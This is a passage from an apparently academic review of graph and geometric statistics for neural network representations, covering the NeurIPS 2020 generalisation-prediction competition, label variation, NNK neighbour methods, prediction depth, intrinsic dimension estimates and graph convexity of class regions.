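A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, set a stricter test the same year. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes its rules. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to rank networks by their generalisation gap. This gap is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on training data. The organisers had trained the networks until they classified nearly all their training images correctly, or to a fixed training loss. Ranking them by generalisation gap was therefore essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out.

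The networks came in groups called tasks, each with one dataset and one family of architectures. Networks within a task differed in hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers. Entrants could download the 150 networks of Tasks 1 and 2 and see how well each one generalised. They couldn't see the networks of Tasks 4 and 5 (there was no Task 3), but a public leaderboard showed entrants' scores on these tasks. Scores on Tasks 6 to 9 determined the result. Each team had one submission for these and learned its score only after the competition.

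#### Scoring

The scoring compares networks in pairs. For each pair, let $V_g$ record which network has the larger generalisation gap, and let $V_\mu$ record which has the larger value of the entrant's measure. The mutual information $I(V_g;V_\mu)$ is how much knowing $V_\mu$ reduces uncertainty about $V_g$.

A measure could do well here simply by detecting some hyperparameter that affects generalisation. If deeper networks generalised better, for example, counting layers would be enough. The organisers therefore chose a set $O$ of hyperparameters, grouped together the networks with the same values of these, and compared only pairs within a group. They then divided the average information by the average uncertainty in $V_g$, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and took the worst result over different choices of $O$:

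$$
\text{score} = \min_{O}\ \frac{I(V_g;V_\mu\mid O)}{H(V_g\mid O)} .
$$

$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about $V_g$ before the measure is known. The published scores are percentages. A measure that only detects depth scores near 0, because it adds no information about $V_g$ once $O$ includes depth.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, show why it matters to group networks by depth. They studied a measure of the size of a network's weights on the public networks. In Task 2, the measure fell as test accuracy rose when they pooled all depths, but at a fixed depth it tended to rise with accuracy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney did not test graph statistics, but label variation also changes with depth, so pooling depths could produce a similar reversal.

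The scores look low because mutual information is a demanding scale. If a measure ordered a share $p$ of the pairs correctly in every group, its score would be

$$
100\,\bigl(1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr).
$$

Ordering 68% of pairs correctly would give a score of about 10, and 77% would give about 22. The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so a measure that ordered every pair backwards would score 100. A high score therefore shows that label variation carries information about generalisation, but not whether lower variation goes with better or worse generalisation.

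#### Why the entry used mixed images

Label variation can be misleading when training accuracy is nearly perfect, because a network that does badly on new images can still place its training images in neat clusters by class. Lassance and colleagues warn in their competition paper that heavy overfitting can lead to low label variation.

To reduce this risk, they built their graphs from mixup images, which blend two training images and their labels in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label (0.7, 0.3). In the ordered-pair formula, an unweighted edge between this picture and a pure cat contributes $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$ for each order of the pair, and an edge to a pure dog contributes $0.7^2+0.7^2=0.98$. An edge between a pure cat and a pure dog contributes 2. Label variation is low when blended images lie near images with similar labels. The network cannot achieve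 this just by memorising where each training image belongs.

For the final submission, the team built one graph of about 500 blended images at the layer before the output. They set $k=1$, which linked each image to its single nearest neighbour. They then ignored differences in similarity and normalised the graph by degree.

#### Results

The entry came third of 24, with an average score of 9.99 on the final tasks. The runner-up scored 10.16 and the winner 22.92.

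| Final task | Images | Winner | Label variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 102 kinds of flower | 43.99 | 13.90 |
| 7 | 37 breeds of pet | 12.59 | 7.56 |
| 8 | clothing | 9.24 | 16.23 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10 | 25.86 | 2.28 |
| Average | | 22.92 | 9.99 |

Label variation beat the winning measure on the clothing images but was almost uninformative on Task 9. By the formula above, its scores correspond to ordering between 59% and 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is much too weak for choosing between two particular networks.

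Some of the spread may be noise from the choice of images. In earlier tests the team took the median over 80 graphs, but because of a time limit it submitted a version that used only one. Using one graph instead of 80 lowered the Task 2 score from 16.82 to 6.44. Lassance and colleagues note that Tasks 7, 8 and 9 used at most 7% of the allowed time, so there was time for more graphs on those tasks.

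### Tuning a statistic on known networks

One of the team's earlier variants took the largest label variation among the last three layers. Another took the average change in label variation from one of these layers to the next. Neither used mixup.

| Variant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Public average | Task 4 | Task 5 | Hidden average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the last three layers | 27.74 | 37.44 | 32.6 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
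| Change across the last three layers | 9.31 | 19.58 | 14.45 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Layer before the output, mixup, 80 graphs | 5.61 | 16.82 | 11.22 | 15.42 | 10.66 | 13.04 |

The first variant's average fell from 32.6 on the public networks to 0.37 on the hidden ones. This means the share of pairs in the right order fell from about 82% to about 54%. The variant with the best public score had the worst score on the hidden networks.

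Label variation has no parameters to train, but it can still overfit through the choice of similarity measure, $k$, layers, normalisation and way of combining layers. Lassance and colleagues tried many more settings than they report and present only the best. When a team knows how well 150 networks generalise and tries enough variants, some variant is likely to fit those networks by chance.

Luck may be only part of the explanation. Tasks 4 and 5 used a different dataset and networks of a different design, so the early variants may have picked up something real that holds only for the public networks. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), a paper on another entry, also reports that different measures predict generalisation well on different tasks. Either way, a high correlation on the networks used to design a statistic is very weak evidence that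 the statistic will do well on other networks. This also applies to the smoothness gap, which nobody had tried on hidden networks when the thesis reported it.

Tasks 4 and 5 were only partly a fresh test, because the team could see its scores on them and adjust. The score of 9.99 on the final tasks is the best evidence for label variation, because the team had no feedback on those tasks before its one submission.

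### What won, and what came later

The winning entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), also measured class separation, but without a graph. It multiplied the Davies–Bouldin index by the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The index divides the spread within two classes by the distance between their centres and averages the result over pairs of classes.

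Unlike label variation, the Davies–Bouldin index keeps falling as separated classes move further apart. In the six-point example, with spread measured as the average distance to the class centre, the index falls from 0.38 at the original gap of 1.5 to 0.27 at a gap of 3 and 0.11 at a gap of 10. Label variation is 0 at both of the larger gaps. This difference could be one reason the winner did better, but the two entries also differed in layer, in type of mixup and in their use of the network's output, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

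Natekar and Sharma's results on the public tasks also make it unclear how much the graph contributed to the third-placed entry. Their error rate on blended images, used alone, scored 0.00 on Task 1 and 22.75 on Task 2. Label variation with 80 graphs did better on Task 1, scoring 5.61, but worse on Task 2, scoring 16.82. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of their method mattered most.

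The runner-up did not use a graph either. In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) measured how much a network's output changes when its input images are altered, for example by flipping them or changing their colour saturation.

After the competition, the organisers released the networks, and researchers used them to test new measures. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, trained an image generator on each task's training set and used the classifier's accuracy on the generated images to estimate its accuracy on real test images. They tested six tasks, leaving out the flowers and pets, which were unsuited to standard generator training. Their scores ranged from 30.25 to 62.62, higher than label variation's on all six. *Input margins can predict generalization too* objects that this method,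 though useful in practice, doesn't link generalisation to any property of the network. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, reports good results on the same benchmark with a measure that does. It uses the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's decision changes, and accounts for the directions in which the data vary.

No one seems to have independently rerun label variation. Zhang and colleagues include it in their comparison, but their figures match those Lassance and colleagues had already published. These figures also mix two versions of the method, which used 80 graphs for Tasks 4 and 5 and a single graph for the other four. It is unknown how well the 80-graph version would do on the final tasks.

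## Labels and distances of a point's neighbours

Label variation and modularity each summarise a whole graph in one number. The labels of a single point's neighbours can predict that point's label, and the distances to those neighbours give an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension.

### Predicting a hidden label

Shekkizhar and Ortega's DeepNNK replaces a network's final classification step with a vote among NNK neighbours. Given an input $x$, it looks for NNK neighbours among the training images, using the activations of the layer before the output. It then averages the neighbours' labels $y_i$, weighted by their NNK weights $\theta_i$:

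$$
\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i \theta_i\,y_i}{\sum_i \theta_i}.
$$

The same formula works for a training image if the image is left out of its own neighbour search. The leave-one-out error is the share of training images that the vote then misclassifies. DeepNNK uses it to estimate the error on new data without holding back a validation set. In the six-point example, point 3 has neighbours 2 (class A, weight 0.593) and 4 (class B, weight 0.299). The average is 66% class A, so the vote correctly assigns point 3 to class A. The vote is also correct for the other five points, so the leave-one-out error is 0.

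DeepNNK hides an image's label only from the vote, after the network has trained on it, whereas a true leave-one-out test would retrain the network without the image. Memorisation can therefore make the error too low, just as it can lower label variation. Near-duplicates can also make it too low, because a training image with a near-copy still has a correctly labelled neighbour when its own label is hidden. Shekkizhar and Ortega show CIFAR-10 test images whose neighbours are almost copies of them.

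Shekkizhar and Ortega also prove that the leave-one-out error differs from the vote's true error by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most

$$
2e^{-N\epsilon^2/18}+6e^{-N\epsilon^3/(108\,\bar k\,(2+\gamma))},
$$

where $N$ is the number of training points, $\bar k$ is the average number of NNK neighbours, and $\gamma$ is the largest number of points that share one nearest neighbour. Hubs make $\gamma$ large and weaken the bound. Even in the best case, with $\bar k=\gamma=1$, the bound for $\epsilon=0.05$ only drops below 1 at about 4.6 million training points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

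The main experiment used three versions of a small CIFAR-10 network: one with measures against overfitting, one with the same measures but half the channels, and one without the measures. Shekkizhar and Ortega interpret a leave-one-out error above the network's training error as a sign of overfitting, and one below it as a sign of underfitting. The experiment is a weak test of this rule because it compared only three networks, which had similar test errors. On a much larger network, the vote reached 97.3% test accuracy, about the same as the network's own output. It also gives users a short list of training images to inspect for each prediction. Adversarial and computer-generated images had fewer NNK neighbours on average than real ones.

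### Stopping training channel by channel

A network can start to overfit if it trains for too long, so people usually hold back a validation set and stop training when the error on it hasn't improved for a set number of checks. In *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) instead use the leave-one-out error, computed separately for each channel in the layer before the output. A single channel has far fewer activations than the whole layer, which reduces the problems of high dimension. Bonet and colleagues also conjecture that channels learn at different speeds.

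Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
2. For each channel that is still training, build an NNK graph from its activations and compute the leave-one-out error.
3. If this is the channel's lowest error so far, save the whole network's weights and reset the channel's patience counter. Otherwise, lower the counter by one.
4. When a channel's counter reaches zero, freeze its weights.
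5. When every channel is frozen, stop and return to the last saved weights.

A frozen channel's activations still change because the earlier layers keep training. A new low in any channel triggers a save, so a chance fluctuation in a useless channel can determine the final model.

Bonet and colleagues tested the rule on two CIFAR-10 classes, planes and ships, with four convolutional layers of five channels each. They used 15 candidate neighbours, a patience of 20 epochs and ten random starts. Some channels stayed at an error near 0.5, no better than guessing. The useful ones reached 0.2 to 0.3, or below 0.2 when training included dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero to prevent overfitting. Without dropout, the error of most channels reached its minimum at about the same time as the test loss.

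All the NNK rules gave higher test accuracy than the baseline, which held back 20% of the labelled images for validation. DeepNNK on the whole layer did best but needed many more epochs, while the channel-wise rule with cosine similarity gave the best compromise between accuracy and training time. The channel-wise rule also beat the baseline with only 1,000 labelled images. A few runs stopped too early.

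The network trained on all the labelled images when using the NNK rules but on only 80% of them in the baseline, so the extra data could explain the higher accuracy even if the stopping point was no better. Retraining the baseline network on all the images, for the number of epochs selected with the validation set, would separate the effect of the extra data from that of the stopping point.

The method takes a lot of computation because each check requires computing a neighbourhood for every training image in every channel. Checking every ten epochs instead of every epoch brought the running time close to the baseline's, with similar accuracy.

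A test with two classes and five channels is weak evidence about larger networks. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so each check would need about a hundred times as many graphs. Adding classes is a harder problem, because a channel that only separates cats from dogs is useful to a ten-class network but would have a high leave-one-out error on its own. The rule might then freeze it at the wrong time.

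### Prediction depth

A point's neighbours can vote on its class at every layer, not only the last. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) takes this vote among the 30 nearest training images at the input, after successive layers and at the output. The point's prediction depth is the first layer from which the result of the vote always matches the network's final prediction.

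Suppose the votes on a photograph, from the input (layer 0) to layer 5, are plane, plane, bird, plane, bird, bird, and the network answers "bird". The prediction depth is 4, because the vote at layer 3 is "plane". The definition uses the network's answer, not the true label, so a misclassified image can have a low depth.

Prediction depth matches intuitions about difficulty. Images with a high depth tended to be mislabelled or confusing, and the average depth was lowest for clothing images and highest for CIFAR-100. Baldock and colleagues also trained 25 ResNet-18s on each dataset, measured each test image's depth in one network, and counted how many of the other 24 agreed on its class. More of them agreed when the depth was low, and predictions with a low depth were more often correct.

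In another experiment, 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images had random labels. Classifying these images by their neighbours in the early layers gave many of them their original classes, and only in later layers were they grouped by their random labels. During training, the network also predicted their original classes first and their random labels later.

Images with smaller margins also tended to have greater depth. Over 25 VGG16 networks, an image's average depth had a correlation of −0.69 with its distance from the nearest input that would change the network's answer, and −0.70 with the gap between the two highest output scores. Baldock and colleagues then tested whether smaller output gaps would come with later predictions by replacing the standard loss with one that doesn't reward confident answers. The average gap fell from 16 to 0.0002, and neighbour votes on the training images became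 accurate only in the last layers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but they had also changed the optimiser and the learning rate, and accuracy on new images was barely better than in an untrained network. They say that many unknown factors may have contributed.

Their most striking result concerns images that have a high prediction depth when the network hasn't trained on them but a low one when it has. For the 100 most extreme CIFAR-10 examples, the full network was right 25% of the time, while a neighbour vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. However, finding these images requires networks trained on them with their true labels. Nobody could pick them out of unlabelled photographs, so the result doesn't offer a way to raise accuracy in use. A low prediction depth also doesn't mean that later layers are unnecessary, because the network itself doesn't use these votes.

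### Intrinsic dimension from two distances

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

Suppose that the points around $x$ are scattered at random with constant density in $d$ dimensions, and that the two nearest lie at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. A ball of radius $r$ has volume $\omega_d r^d$, where $\omega_d$ is a constant. The volume out to the first neighbour is therefore $V_1=\omega_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the first and the second has volume $V_2=\omega_d(r_2^d-r_1^d)$. These two volumes are independent and have the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. The density cancels in their ratio:

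$$
P\!\left(\frac{V_2}{V_1}>t\right)=\frac{1}{1+t}.
$$

If $\mu=r_2/r_1$, then $V_2/V_1=\mu^d-1$, and so

$$
P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.
$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true of only about one point in a thousand. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$
\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.
$$

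Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of $\mu$ and discard the largest 10% of ratios, because a few extreme values can distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, the estimated dimension was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

The method needs many points. The six points in the toy example lie on a line, but the formula gives them a dimension of 2.7 because they are few and evenly rather than randomly spaced.

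The estimate of intrinsic dimension also becomes less reliable as dimension rises. In 100 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only 0.7% farther away than the first, and in practice the estimates are too low. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) treats any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With a sample of about 1,000 points, the estimate was correctly 2. With more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an extension called Gride, which compares more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth, to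 estimate dimension at larger scales without discarding data.

### Dimension and accuracy in image networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. Within a single class of images, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at 100 to 120, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network.

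They then estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images of all classes. It ranged from about 12 in the 152-layer ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower dimension did better on test images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94 over all 14 networks and 0.99 within the ResNets.

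Two controls support a link between learning and the way the estimate changes across layers. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate hardly changed from layer to layer. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimate fell in the second half of the network when the labels were correct, but rose when they were shuffled and the network could only memorise them.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Five ResNets are a very small sample, and since deeper ResNets also have lower error, ranking them by number of layers would work just as well. The scoring of the 2020 competition was designed to exclude this kind of success. All 14 networks also shared one dataset, and Ansuini and colleagues didn't use the correlation to predict the accuracy of other networks.

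They propose that the early rise occurs because the first layers remove strong but irrelevant variation. To test this, they changed the brightness of each handwritten digit by a large random amount, the same for every pixel. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, because differences in brightness were now much larger than all other differences. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and its estimates rose and then fell with depth, whereas there had been no early rise on the original digits.

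*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also warns that stretching one coordinate enough can reduce the measured dimension to one without changing the true dimension. On the paper's artificial data, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

### What the estimates measure

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the early rise cannot be a rise in true dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz functions, which never increase the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. Such a function cannot turn a curve into a surface, so true dimension can stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but never rise. Estimating the dimension of each class separately doesn't resolve the conflict, because in a ResNet-34 those estimates rose too.

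They conclude that the estimates are not even a relative guide to the true dimension. This is right for the mathematical definition, which concerns infinitely small distances. The brightness experiment also shows this, because the estimate fell from 13 to 3 even though adding a new kind of variation cannot lower the true dimension. But Facco and colleagues wanted to count the directions in which data vary appreciably at a chosen scale, not at infinitely small distances. That number can rise when a layer shrinks one dominant direction. The proof means that the estimates can't be used to compare true dimensions, but it doesn't affect their correlation with accuracy.

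To find what drives the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer also ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and took each layer's representation of the last token. In the early layers, the distances to near and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, adding 5 to distances of 2 and 3 lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.14. A ratio closer to 1 gives a higher dimension estimate. Layer width cannot explain the higher estimates, because it was 4,096 throughout.

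The estimates followed a pattern very similar to that of an entropy measure, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in image networks. An earlier result from Ansuini and colleagues seems to conflict with this. The number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance changed with depth in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, but the TwoNN estimates did not. Both results can be true, because the entropy and the number of directions summarise the variance differently, but it is not yet settled whether variance explains the estimates.

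In *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, Hadfield (2026) also finds that TwoNN underestimates known dimensions. He proposes a measure derived from a cloud of Gaussian points stretched by a different amount along each axis. By this measure, dimension fell as token embeddings passed through BERT and a small DeepSeek model.

### Language models and accuracy

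The strong correlation between dimension and accuracy has not carried over to language models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and estimated dimension at the last token of each question. Within the Llama family, a lower dimension in the final layer tended to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of this correlation varied greatly between datasets. Across all the models that beat the baseline accuracy, there was no correlation.

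Joshi and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared layers within one model. They applied each model's output step to its intermediate layers to see what answer each layer would give. They also measured dimension in the output of each layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. Dimension rose and then fell with depth, and on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, accuracy rose most sharply just after that peak. Joshi and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

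The pattern also depends on the task and on where one measures. When Joshi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to the larger Pythia models and measured each layer's full representation, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point, not a peak. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) reports that in an image generator trained without labels, neighbours belonged to the same class in the middle of the network, where the estimated dimension was lowest. So neither a peak nor a low point is a general sign that the network has computed the answer by that layer.

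## Shortest paths and the convexity of class regions

The statistics so far depend on single edges or on a point's nearest neighbours. Paths of many edges across the graph can show whether one member of a class can be reached from another without leaving the class. Graph convexity, a statistic from Tětková and colleagues, measures this.

### Why convex regions might help

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a disc but not a crescent. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors holds that people represent things as points in a "conceptual space", where similar things lie close together, and that natural concepts such as colours occupy convex regions of this space. If so, someone who has seen two shades called green can infer that every shade between them is green too.

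In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams assign each object to the category with the nearest prototype, a typical member such as a robin for birds. This rule also produces convex regions whenever distance is Euclidean (straight-line). A learner then has to remember only one point per category, which might explain how people can learn a category from a few examples.

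Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, objects that these advantages come from the prototypes and don't require convexity. A region only needs to be star-shaped, meaning that the line from the prototype to any member stays inside the region. Gärdenfors and Williams themselves note that sorting by nearest prototype can give star-shaped regions that are not convex if distance is the sum of the differences along each axis. The theory is therefore a reason to look for convexity in networks, but it doesn't establish that good representations need it.

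### Paths through the graph

Tětková and colleagues connect each input to its ten nearest neighbours and give each edge a length, the Euclidean distance between its two ends. They then take two members $x$ and $y$ of a class $A$ and find the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from $x$ and always moves on to the closest point it has not yet dealt with. If the path passes through $n$ intermediate points $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the pair's score is the share of these points that belong to the class:

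$$
s(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[v_i\in A].
$$

A pair joined by an edge scores 1, and a pair with no path scores 0. The graph convexity of a class is the average score over a random sample of its pairs, and a layer's graph convexity is the average over its classes.

The six-point graph with $k=2$ has a graph convexity of 1, although the edge 3-4 runs between the classes. Every pair of points in the same class shares an edge, so no shortest path between them uses 3-4. With $k=3$, five of the eleven edges run between the classes and modularity drops to 0.05, but graph convexity is still 1. High graph convexity therefore doesn't mean that a class is well separated from the others.

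A class here consists of the inputs that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. A model that has only been pretrained on unlabelled data does not assign classes, so Tětková and colleagues freeze it, train a linear classifier (a linear probe) on its last layer, and use the probe's predictions as labels at every layer.

### Straight lines between representations

Their other measure, Euclidean convexity, needs no graph. It takes ten equally spaced points on the straight line between two representations, feeds each through the rest of the network, and counts the share assigned to the right class. These interpolated points may not correspond to any possible input, whereas every point on a graph path is the representation of a real input.

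At the last layer, Euclidean convexity is always 100%. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations, so the scores change at a constant rate along a straight line. If class A has the highest score at both ends, it has the highest score everywhere in between. This also holds for an untrained network, so the 100% is not evidence of learning.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. Suppose the toy layer receives three more inputs of class A, with activations −10, −9 and −8, and the classifier's boundary lies between 2 and 3.5. Everything from −10 to 2 belongs to class A, so the class has a Euclidean convexity of 1. But with $k=2$ the new points form a separate triangle, and no path connects them to the other three members. Of the 15 pairs in class A, nine have no path and score 0, so graph convexity is 0.4. The opposite happens when one class lies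 along a horseshoe and another fills the opening. Graph paths follow the curve and stay in the class, but a straight line between the tips crosses the other class.

Real networks show the same kind of disagreement. In the last layer of a pretrained model of blood-cell images, Euclidean convexity was 100%, as guaranteed, but graph convexity was 78.4%. Across all the classes that Tětková and colleagues studied, the two measures had a correlation of 0.57.

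Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, tested 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-50. The straight line joining the two points stayed entirely in the class for 19 pairs at the input, 14 at an early layer and all 25 at the last layer. For the remaining pairs, they found a bent path that stayed in the class. With so few pairs, the drop from 19 to 14 could be chance. The bent paths are also weak evidence that classes are connected, because there are a great many ways to bend a line in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

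A disadvantage of graph convexity is that it can depend on how individual neurons are scaled. If we multiply one neuron's activations by ten and divide the next layer's weights for that neuron by ten, the network computes the same function. Euclidean convexity doesn't change either, because invertible linear maps preserve it. But that neuron now contributes much more to the distances, which can change the nearest neighbours, the shortest paths and therefore graph convexity. Tětková and colleagues prove that graph convexity stays the same when a change preserves all distances or scales them equally, but rescaling a single neuron generally does neither.

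### Five kinds of data

They measured both kinds of convexity in five pretrained models, before and after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

| Data | Model | Classes | Graph convexity with random labels | Accuracy with probe | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | 21-layer convolutional network | 4 | 25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
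| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Blood-cell images | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

The random-label column is the null baseline. If labels are unrelated to position, a point on a path between two members of a class belongs to that class with probability about $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Every measured score was well above this level. The baseline is about $1/4$ for the four movement classes and $1/1000$ for the thousand ImageNet classes, so their raw scores can't be compared.

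Convexity generally rose with depth, and fine-tuning generally raised it further. In the blood-cell model, fine-tuning raised last-layer graph convexity from 78.4% to 98.9%. In the pretrained text model, however, graph convexity stayed roughly constant across layers, while Euclidean convexity rose steeply in the second half of the layers.

Fine-tuning can make the categories a network is trained to recognise more convex and other categories less so. In *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024) fine-tuned speech models to recognise either words or speakers, and computed graph convexity from the true labels instead of the models' predictions. Training on words raised the convexity of words to nearly 100% in the later layers but sharply lowered that of speakers. Training on speakers did the reverse. The paper also uses the convexity score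 to choose which layers to remove.

### Convexity before fine-tuning and recall afterwards

If convexity helps learning, classes that are more convex in the pretrained model should be easier to learn in fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues tested this by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall (the share of its members that the network classifies correctly) afterwards. Their 2023 preprint reports correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, over a selection of classes from all five domains.

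The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, and its supplement has more detailed figures. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the correlation between graph convexity and recall was 0.265. With so many classes this is very unlikely to be chance, but it means that convexity explains only about 7% of the variance in recall. The supplement also fits a straight line to the last-layer results in each domain:

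| Data | Classes | Variance in recall explained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 69.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 0.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 12.1% |
| Blood-cell images | 8 | 18.3% |
| All domains, with 50 of the ImageNet classes | 92 | 26.8% |

The 69% for movement comes from four points, and four unrelated points would fit a line at least that well about one time in six. We can learn little from the figure for spoken digits either, because the fine-tuned model was 99.9% accurate, so recall hardly varied. The pooled figure is higher than four of the five separate ones, probably because it also reflects differences between domains. A task with eight classes tends to have both higher convexity and higher recall than one with a thousand, whether or not convexity helps learning.

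The Technical University of Denmark, where the study was done, described the result much more strongly in its announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*. According to Jensen (2025), who wrote it, a model learns a specialist task better the more convex its regions are. This is true only as a weak average tendency, and only the ImageNet result has enough classes to be solid evidence for it.

### Convexity or separation

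A class may be convex because the pretrained model already separates it well from the others, and such a class would be easier to learn anyway. A good test would check whether, among classes with the same recall under the linear probe, the more convex ones do better after fine-tuning. Neither the preprint nor the 2025 supplement reports this comparison, although Tětková and colleagues had already trained the probes.

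The comparison matters more because they use predicted labels. If the probe rarely predicts a class, that class has few members in the graph, and a shortest path between two of them is more likely to pass through other classes. Low recall before fine-tuning could therefore lower the convexity score by itself. Part of the score's correlation with recall after fine-tuning may then only show that classes that are hard for the probe stay hard after fine-tuning.

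In the supplement, Tětková and colleagues compare convexity with measures of separation, but for clusters instead of classes. They applied 24 variants of clustering algorithms to 5,000 ImageNet images and scored each result. Graph convexity, adjusted for the number of clusters, had a correlation of 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Its correlation with the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are well separated, was −0.71. They argue that, because these correlations are not perfect, convexity captures something extra. But any two imperfect measures of separation would also differ somewhat, so the difference might not help to predict anything.

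Over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, convexity's correlations with three estimates of intrinsic dimension were all between −0.08 and 0.09, so convexity is not just a proxy for dimension. None of those estimates had a correlation above 0.09 with recall either. Ansuini and colleagues found a strong link between dimension and accuracy when comparing whole networks, but it doesn't seem to hold between classes within one network.

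The best evidence that convexity matters apart from separation comes from a colour experiment by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), described in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. They generated many artificial ways of dividing colour space into seven categories and trained small networks to name colours accordingly. They defined a category's degree of convexity as its size divided by the size of the smallest convex region that contains it. After a fixed amount of training, the networks classified unseen colours more accurately when the categories were more convex. This remained true after controlling for linear separability (whether flat boundaries can divide the categories).

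In that experiment, though, the researchers set the convexity of the categories in the input space when they generated them. Graph convexity describes representations that a network has already learned. The colour result makes it plausible that convex categories are easier to learn, but graph convexity still has to be tested separately against linear separability.

### Human odd-one-out judgements

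Gärdenfors' theory is about people, so one might expect networks with convex categories to judge similarity as people do. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. They used photographs of everyday objects for which people had made millions of judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. For a network, they found the two pictures whose representations have the highest cosine similarity and took the third as its answer. Guessing would match the human answer 33% of the time, and people agree with one another 67% of the time.

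They compared this agreement with graph convexity for 27 broad object categories, layer by layer, in six image models before and after fine-tuning. In the first half of the layers, the correlation was 0.91. In the second half, it was 0.4 for the pretrained models and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. Both quantities rise with depth in the early layers, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated, so the 0.91 is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems. Convexity can also be high when agreement is low. The last layer of the smaller pretrained ViT had a convexity of 56.5%, far above the baseline of about 4%, but matched human answers only 34.7% of the time.

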